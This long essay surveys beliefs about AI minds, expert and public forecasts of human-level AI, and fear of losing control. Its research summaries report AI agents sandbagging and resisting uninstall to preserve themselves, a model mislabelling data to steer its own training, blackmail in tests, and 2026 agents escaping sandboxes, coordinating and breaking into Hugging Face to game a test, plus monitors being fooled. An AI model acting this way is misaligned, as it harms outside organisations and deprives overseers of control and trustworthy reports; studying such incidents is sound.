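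Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out what the agents were protecting. In one comparison, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences, which looks like self-protection. In another, a coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10% of runs, but in 54% when its memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents also resisted a budget cut at least as often when it threatened an ordinary software tool as when it threatened them. The researchers therefore define self-preservation by behaviour alone and make no claim about intent. To test whether the agents were only playing along with the scenario, they told some of them that they were in an evaluation, and the rate of self-preservation fell only from 68% to 60%.

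Misaligned behaviour can come from values that most people would admire. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models read records of another AI refusing to help with projects such as mass surveillance, then labelled whether that AI had followed its instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said that this label would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When they said that the label would have the opposite effect, it gave the wrong label 3% of the time. Other companies' models mostly did much better, but the researchers had chosen records likely to elicit this behaviour from Claude models, so the figures can't be used to rank developers. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 gave false answers to influence how people train AI, with no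 sign of malice towards anyone.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 earlier studies on whether they measured what they set out to measure and whether their results would carry over to real use. No study scored highly on the second question. Several of the reviewers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, yet the group rated the evidence for a loss of control only "weakly plausible". They meant that the evidence is thin and artificial, not that the danger is small. Their review stops at systems from mid-2025, so it omits most of the experiments from 2026, when some AI agents also caused trouble outside the laboratory.

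### Does real agency need a living body?

Some scientists still hold a version of Searle's view in which agency requires life rather than consciousness. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argued in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024) that only living things are true agents. In his account, an organism has goals of its own because it must constantly rebuild itself or die, which makes some things good or bad for it whether or not anyone else cares. A program gets its target from outside and loses nothing if it fails. Jaeger concluded that discussions of AI should focus on the dangers of existing tools rather than on machines with real agency, which he considered very unlikely.

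The experiments give this view some support. Nobody has found an AI that invented a final goal from nothing, and much of what the agents did can be traced to an assigned task, the values their developers trained into them, or stories in their training text. Many of the agents also showed no consistent concern for their own survival, as one would expect of a system with nothing at stake.

But a goal given to a system can do as much damage as one it forms itself. The boat's program had nothing to gain from points, yet it pursued them at the expense of the race. If only living things count as agents, then AI systems are not agents, and people need another word for software that makes plans and carries them out. Jaeger's argument gives a reason to expect that AI will not develop ambitions unrelated to its training, but not that training will always produce the ambitions developers intended.

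### If the models turn out to be conscious

Whether any current model has experiences is an open question. Some theories tie consciousness to how a system processes information, and a machine could meet their conditions, while others tie it to living bodies. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long checked AI systems against several of the information-processing theories and found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Asking the models doesn't help, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing and developers then trained them in how to describe themselves.

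The verdicts on the two beliefs are the same whether or not today's models are conscious. If they are not, Searle's reassurance was wrong, because machines without consciousness can sabotage work and ignore orders to stop. If they are, they no longer count as examples against him, but the boat-racing program still does, because it is a far simpler system and it pursued a goal that nobody intended. Either way, the belief that a machine without consciousness can be dangerous only through human misuse has failed.

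The most useful evidence on the belief that conscious machines will rebel is the set of zero results in the 2025 study. Claude Opus 4 never blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat nor a conflict, but did so in 96% of runs when it faced both. The model and its weights were the same each time, so if it was conscious at all, it was presumably conscious in both cases. Consciousness alone therefore didn't make it blackmail anyone. Changes in its situation did, and changes in training later removed most of the behaviour. The verdict on this belief therefore stands. It held for misaligned behaviour, though for a different reason, and it is undecided for loss of control.

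### What people believe now

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and deserved legal protection. His main evidence was his conversations with it, in which it wrote that it was afraid of being switched off. Google rejected the claim and fired him. A system trained on human writing will produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything, so they are weak evidence either way.

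Many Americans were already open to the idea that AI could be sentient. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of representative samples of US adults in 2021 and 2023. By 2023, one in five thought some existing AI was sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The typical respondent expected sentient AI within five years. The 2016 CBS poll, in which eight in ten said computers could never be truly alive, is not directly comparable, because a person could think a machine has feelings without calling it alive.

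In a 2024 survey, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. The median American put the chance that AI with subjective experience already existed at 5%, and the chance that it would exist by 2034 at 30%. AI researchers gave medians of 1% and 25%. The two groups were closer on this than on many other questions about AI, perhaps because neither has a test for subjective experience.

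In 2014, O'Gorman worried less about machines having minds than about people treating them as if they did. Some chatbot users clearly do this now. It would be the opposite mistake to wait until machines have minds before taking precautions. In the 2023 surveys, 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI. There are reasons for such a ban besides human safety, such as sparing the machines from suffering. But it would not have prevented any of the behaviour in these experiments unless somebody could first show that the models were sentient.

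## How soon human-level AI was expected

Whether people worried about thinking machines also depended on how soon they expected them. No known poll from 2010 to 2015 asked the American public when such machines would arrive, but YouGov asked a similar question, and several researchers asked experts for dates.

### "In my lifetime"

In December 2014, after Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reported that 78% of Americans thought scientists were likely to develop "full artificial intelligence" some day, with 35% calling this very likely and 43% somewhat likely. Sixty-eight percent thought they were at least somewhat likely to live to see it, but only 21% thought this very likely.

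YouGov's article described AI as computers that can "think" like humans and do tasks that normally require human intelligence. Its example of existing AI was a phone that guesses the next word of a text message. "Full" AI therefore had to be something more, but the article didn't specify how much more.

A lifetime is also an imprecise deadline, because it depends on the respondent's age. An American aged 75 in 2014 could expect to live until about 2027, and one aged 20 until about 2074. A 20-year-old who expected to see full AI would therefore be right if it arrived at any time before about 2074. Most of the 68% had also called it only "somewhat likely", which could mean any probability from just over 50% to 75%.

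### Experts who gave years

In 2011 and 2012, the blogger Alexander Kruel asked experts by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that would be about as good as people at programming, engineering, mathematics and science, "or better, perhaps unevenly", assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 people, but only 20 gave all three dates. Their median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070.

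The sample was small and far from random. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces Kruel's email, which described an informal interview for LessWrong, an online community where many members already worried about AI. AI Impacts classified 27 interviewees whose answers were detailed enough to use. Ten worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines with abilities as broad as a person's, and 13 did other AI research. AGI researchers were a small minority in the field, and people seldom choose to work on something they expect to be impossible.

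In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They approached four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people approached, 170 replied.

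| Who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviewees (20) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI conferences (72) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Most-cited AI authors (29) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups in the larger survey (170) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The response rate was 65% among AGI researchers, 29% among the most-cited authors and 10% in the Greek association. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and that the AGI group had been the most likely to reply. The mix of respondents affected the median date, which was ten years later among the most-cited authors than in the whole sample.

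Sceptics may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued since the 1960s that AI was failing, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered. The two most-cited authors among them gave earlier dates than their group's median, but that is too little evidence to rule out a bias in either direction. The published medians also exclude anyone who answered "never". Twenty-eight people gave that answer for the 90% date, and counting them would push the median past 2075.

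Neither set of dates represents what AI experts in general believed. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 100 chose "more than 50 years" or "never". That was a stricter test than Kruel's, but the gap shows how much the answers depended on which experts were asked.

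When Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, 48% picked cognitive science. Between 35% and 40% picked each of neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which together produced most of the progress that followed.

### Americans gave earlier dates than researchers

*High-level machine intelligence*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, reports a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 Americans how soon machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI also combined the answers into a single forecast, which reached 50% in 2026. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had put the 50% date at 2061.

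The researchers had answered a harder question than the public, about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. GovAI doubted that this explained the gap between the two groups' forecasts, because a pilot survey with another definition had also produced early dates. But the pilot asked about AI with the intelligence of an average person, which is easier still, so it can't show that the public would have given early dates for the researchers' question. Another possible explanation is that people with no idea often answer "about 50%". The earliest date offered was ten years away, so that answer would have produced a forecast of roughly 2028.

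Researchers' forecasts were not very firm either. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that the 2016 survey had asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. That wording moved the 50% date almost eighty years later, to 2139, so the respondents probably had no settled view. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 researchers, the 50% date for the "every task" question was 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

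### Always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had searched the literature and found 257 statements about AI's future, dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something near it.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if the author gave a range, and the 50% year if the author gave probabilities. If a prediction concerned something slightly below or above human level, he used its date unadjusted. He and Sotala then calculated the number of years between when each prediction was made and its predicted date. This gap was 16 to 25 years for 21 (34%) of 62 predictions they labelled expert and 13 (39%) of 33 they labelled non-expert. Fifteen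 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters improve by finding out quickly whether their earlier forecasts were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had had that chance. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

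Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how the predictor reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's background.

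| Author's background | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now looked quite different, although AGI researchers resembled futurists. People outside both AI and futurism were the most doubtful, and theirs was the only group whose predictions no longer clustered at 10 to 25 years, though Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. The data therefore no longer supported the claim that expertise makes no difference, but still gave some support to the joke.

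Kruel's median of 2035 was 23 or 24 years ahead, within the range where AI predictions usually cluster. That is a reason to distrust it, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong. If people keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years and it does eventually arrive, the predictions made about twenty years earlier will have been right.

### The problem nobody could put a date on

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only more work and money, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. An example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved statement about prime numbers. They took the problem's age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it, but a mathematician working with an AI proved the hypothesis fourteen years later.

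The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, so the error is 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit, which grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number, holds for every larger number.

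On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The 17-million-line proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's standard library, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. It is therefore correct, even though nobody has read all of it. Mathematicians still have to work out what its new ideas are.

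Alpöge had a large part in the proof. According to his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So the proof doesn't show that an AI could have found it alone.

Claude had needed much less help with an earlier result. In August, Anthropic announced that the model, asked to work on the hypothesis itself, had made progress on a related question. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its work, while the people overseeing it mostly offered encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the full hypothesis. He was talking only about those methods,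 but few readers would have guessed that a proof was three months away.

In July of that year, Alpöge also used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November.

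In early 2026, an Anthropic model scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to AI Catalog. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected machines to take nearly fifty years to produce original high-level mathematics, but it took ten.

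### Programming is not research

AI's programming ability has advanced almost as fast. METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best model, that length was about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). That is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four or five months. By the end of 2026, models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still fail at many of them, and METR's tasks have clear goals, which much real work lacks.

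Research is where AI falls short of Kruel's definition. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further computing time for experiments. They did all the engineering without help and wrote a paper on each question. The original papers' authors graded these as they would conference submissions and rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

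The agents started with ideas similar to the human authors', then tested them on small or artificial datasets and reported weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half the money. A different model, given one of the questions, made nearly all the same mistakes.

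Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and already had a preferred approach to the question. Many human researchers also fail to meet the standard of a top conference. But these scores fell well short of it, and a competent researcher with half the budget left would probably have tried something else.

Epoch AI ran a test with a more objective measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique. The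 test compared the models' attempts with one successful human idea, and most human ideas don't work either.

AI can speed up research without being able to run a project. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But it may well not compound, because faster engineering helps less and less once the slowest step is deciding what to try, which is where the agents did worst.

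### Who was closer

AI in December 2026 is best described as close to meeting Kruel's definition, but not there yet. It is at least as good as most human specialists at mathematics and close to that at programming. It falls short in science, as the failed research projects show, and in the parts of engineering that involve handling physical things. The definition requires AI to be roughly as good as people in all four fields. The words "perhaps unevenly" describe how far it might exceed them in some, though they give an optimist some room to say that the definition has been met.

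That fits the forecasts of Kruel's experts well, since they gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2035. If AI meets his definition in 2030, their median will have been five years too late, compared with ten for Müller and Bostrom's whole sample and twenty for the most-cited authors. If AI meets it after the middle of 2037, Müller and Bostrom's 2040 will be closer than Kruel's 2035. Either way, the comparison favors Kruel's group, because "most human professions" includes much physical work that his question left out.

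Americans surveyed in 2018 gave the earliest date. Near the end of 2026, there are still no machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, but the forecast hasn't failed, because it gave only a 50% chance. The respondents were right to expect rapid progress when most researchers did not, even if some were only guessing.

The belief that full AI would arrive within a lifetime cannot be judged yet, but it looks much more likely to come true than it did in 2014, and the prediction that it would never arrive looks less likely. A young adult who expected it "in my lifetime" cannot be proven wrong until the 2070s, whereas Kruel's experts put 40% of their probability between 2025 and 2035 and could have been badly wrong by now if progress had gone differently.

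## The fear of losing control of AI, 2014 to 2026

In a YouGov poll in December 2014, most Americans thought they would probably live to see full AI. Asked about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, 27% said it probably would and 50% said it probably would not. The fear has spread since then, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from company tests and broken into other organisations' computers.

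### How the wording changed the number

In spring 2015 the Monmouth University Polling Institute asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Forty-four percent were worried, 16% very and 28% somewhat. In March 2016 the British Science Association reported that 36% of the British public saw AI as a threat to humanity's long-term survival, though Robohub noted that the association had not linked to the full survey.

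The same person could give a fearful answer in one of these polls and a calm one in another. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would tell YouGov it "probably would not" happen, but might tell Monmouth they were somewhat worried and agree with the British statement that AI is a threat. The difference between 27% and 44% is therefore more likely due to the questions than to people changing their minds in four months. Only YouGov asked for something like a forecast, and respondents who doubted extinction would happen outnumbered those who expected it by almost two to one.

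The polls also differed on which age group was more afraid. In YouGov's poll, 38% of people under 30 thought AI would probably end humanity, compared with 17% of those over 65. In Monmouth's, 42% of people under 35 were worried, compared with 49% of those aged 55 and over. Young people may have found it easier to imagine AI ending humanity without being more troubled by it.

Monmouth's figures also show how worry varied with education and with how much people had heard about AI.

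| Group | Very or somewhat worried | Not at all worried |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 54% | 21% |
| Some college | 45% | 25% |
| College graduates | 28% | 38% |
| Had heard a lot about AI | 44% | 35% |
| Had heard a little | 42% | 25% |
| Had heard nothing | 47% | 27% |

Graduates were about half as likely to worry as people who had not gone beyond high school. The poll can't show why, but graduates may have known more about computers, or they may worry less about distant threats of any kind. Hearing more about AI made no substantial difference to whether people worried, although those who had heard a lot were much less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good. People who followed the news may have come to see AI in general as more useful without learning anything about extinction, because there was little real news about it in 2015.

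### What experts said in 2015

Newspapers and magazines often contrasted worried celebrities with calm experts. The 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* collected several examples. One was a *Popular Science* article saying that genuine AI researchers did not fear superintelligence and were not installing "firewalled summoning chambers and self-destruct countdowns". Another presented Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then Baidu, as exasperated by talk of AI wiping out humanity. Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others, including Roger Schank, thought the fear came from films. In 2016 the robotics researcher Michael Szollosy wrote for Robohub that people's perceptions of robots and AI were a problem to address, but he also thought nobody should ignore their anxieties.

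The sceptics had a reasonable case. Nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so it was hard to say what would make it safe, and public alarm could have led to bans on useful research.

But some leading researchers shared the worry. Slate Star Codex listed Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would become "practically important" after that. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, thought that future AIs "will not be under our control". Russell answered the charge that the worry was premature by noting that less than 24 hours passed between Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy and Leo Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction. The list included only people who had made strong statements of concern, so it doesn't show how common such concern was among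 experts.

The blog post also argued that the two camps agreed on more than the press suggested. Both thought the AI systems of 2015 were far from human level, and neither wanted to ban research. They mainly disagreed about whether safety research should begin before anyone knew how to build human-level AI.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts how human-level AI would turn out for humanity. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave it 8%. The sample had the weaknesses described earlier, but the result makes it hard to claim that experts as a group dismissed the danger.

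### How expert opinion moved

The best series on expert opinion comes from surveys of researchers who publish at major AI conferences. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and had not published the 2024 results as of October 2025. In each of the first three, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as the example. By this measure, the typical researcher's opinion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, while AI advanced from AlphaGo to ChatGPT.

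The 2023 survey also asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures.

These numbers also depend on the wording. Another group in the same survey gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The 10% and the 5% can't both be right, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause probably made the event easier to imagine. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of something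 as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Who answers matters at least as much as the wording. The audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the discussion began, but people who attend such an event are not a typical group.

Experts' willingness to express the worry publicly changed more than the median did. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as evidence of a broad consensus. But the statement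 contained no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could have signed it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate of the chance of "doom" as below 0.01%, Bengio's as 20% and that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, as 99.9%. The list draws partly on Wikipedia and a campaign group, and the people on it did not all mean the same thing by "doom".

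Some recent figures sound more alarming than they are because they are based on a loose definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause more than that.

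After the break-ins of summer 2026, several current and former AI company employees gave much higher estimates than the survey medians. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment work, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Klainerman (2026) collected other estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three estimates differ in their periods and conditions and come from people who chose to speak up, so averaging them would not be meaningful.

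In the most recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2015, hardly anyone on either side of the argument was asking for even a slowdown.

No large survey has yet shown whether researchers' probabilities rose as well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 for comparison. It put the same question to 241 language models, but they learned from what people have written, so their 10% is not independent of human opinion.

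### How public opinion moved

In January 2023, the Monmouth University Poll again asked Americans how worried they were that AI could threaten human existence. The share who were at least somewhat worried had risen from 44% in 2015 to 55%, and the share who were very worried from 16% to 25%. The margin of error for the change is about 6.5 points, or somewhat more because the 2015 poll's margin leaves out the effect of weighting. The 11-point rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

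News coverage doesn't quite explain the rise in worry. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI had nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%, but they were still about as worried as everyone else. Worry must therefore have increased among people who paid little attention too. At that point ChatGPT had been available for only two months, and the extinction statement was still four months away.

Later polls used different questions. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% in the same poll thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In a September 2026 Public First poll of 2,064 Americans for *Politico*, 17% called AI's destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one,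 according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

| Poll | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, December 2014 | It probably would end humanity | 27% |
| Monmouth, US, spring 2015 | Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% |
| British Science Association, UK, March 2016 | It threatens humanity's long-term survival | 36% |
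| Monmouth, US, January 2023 | Very or somewhat worried, same question as in 2015 | 55% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, US, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Public First for *Politico*, US, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that it destroys humanity | 63% |

Only the two Monmouth figures are directly comparable. YouGov's 27% and 53% don't show that the share doubled, because the later question let people choose "somewhat likely", an easier answer to give than that something probably would happen.

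AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think the pace was too fast (76% against 54%). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to treat human control of AI as a priority, and the parties hardly differed on this. People can want this without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

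Neither the calmer majority of 2014 nor the growth in worry since then is evidence about whether AI could end humanity, because most people have no way to check, and their answers can change with the headlines. The *Politico* poll, for example, took place within a week of Coxon's widely reported resignation. If public worry were based on evidence about AI, we would expect people who followed the subject closely to differ in how worried they were from those who ignored it, but in both of Monmouth's polls the two groups were about equally worried.

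### The agents that got out

People who were not worried often assumed that humans could contain a dangerous AI or switch it off. No known poll measured how many believed this. In a 2016 CBS poll, 68% of Americans said an off button was a good idea, but they did not necessarily think it would work. Until recently, the evidence on whether humans could keep control came mostly from staged experiments, but in July 2026 two companies disclosed real cases.

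OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by running them as agents in sealed-off virtual computers with no internet access, and without many of the safeguards it puts on its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the barriers and reached the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another and dividing up the work. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network.

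Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. An internal research model that the company had never planned to release did most of the damage.

The agents were only trying to pass a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the marking was stricter. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical. Others noted that they were probably exceeding their instructions but went ahead.

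Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI first disclosed its role. Anthropic had checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told to break into a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but they did not need to escape because somebody had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

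Anthropic changed its mind in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and identified two faults in the models' behaviour: they had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. When researchers replayed its run with stronger hints that its surroundings were real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when they gave it unmistakable proof. Another model stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on.

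Anthropic also reported that the models pursued no goal beyond the assigned task, did not coordinate with one another and did not try to escape oversight. A search of 481 million records found no other case as serious. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The researchers were unsure how well a simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

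The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

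### Would an off switch have helped?

The belief that people could reliably contain AI has proved wrong. One company's barrier had a flaw that nobody knew about, and another's was open because of a mistake. A better barrier might have held, but people would have to build every barrier correctly, and agents can make thousands of attempts to get past one.

The off switch has a better record, though using it depended on people noticing that something was wrong. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. In early July, the company's security staff dealt with what looked like a separate problem and closed some of the routes the agents were using. By 8 July, the agents had found others. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as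 OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI then deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

In Anthropic's cases, nobody used an off switch because nobody knew there was a reason to. Each run ended after 10 to 34 hours of work. One took place in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Two of the three organisations in the company's first announcement did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them.

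On 6 August the office of US Congressman Ted Lieu published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). A kill switch can limit the damage, but it needs a monitor that can detect when it should be used. OpenAI found afterwards that its newer monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

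It is still unclear whether the belief that people can always switch AI off is correct. People could switch it off in these cases, but a more capable system might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed, or copy itself to computers its developers don't control.

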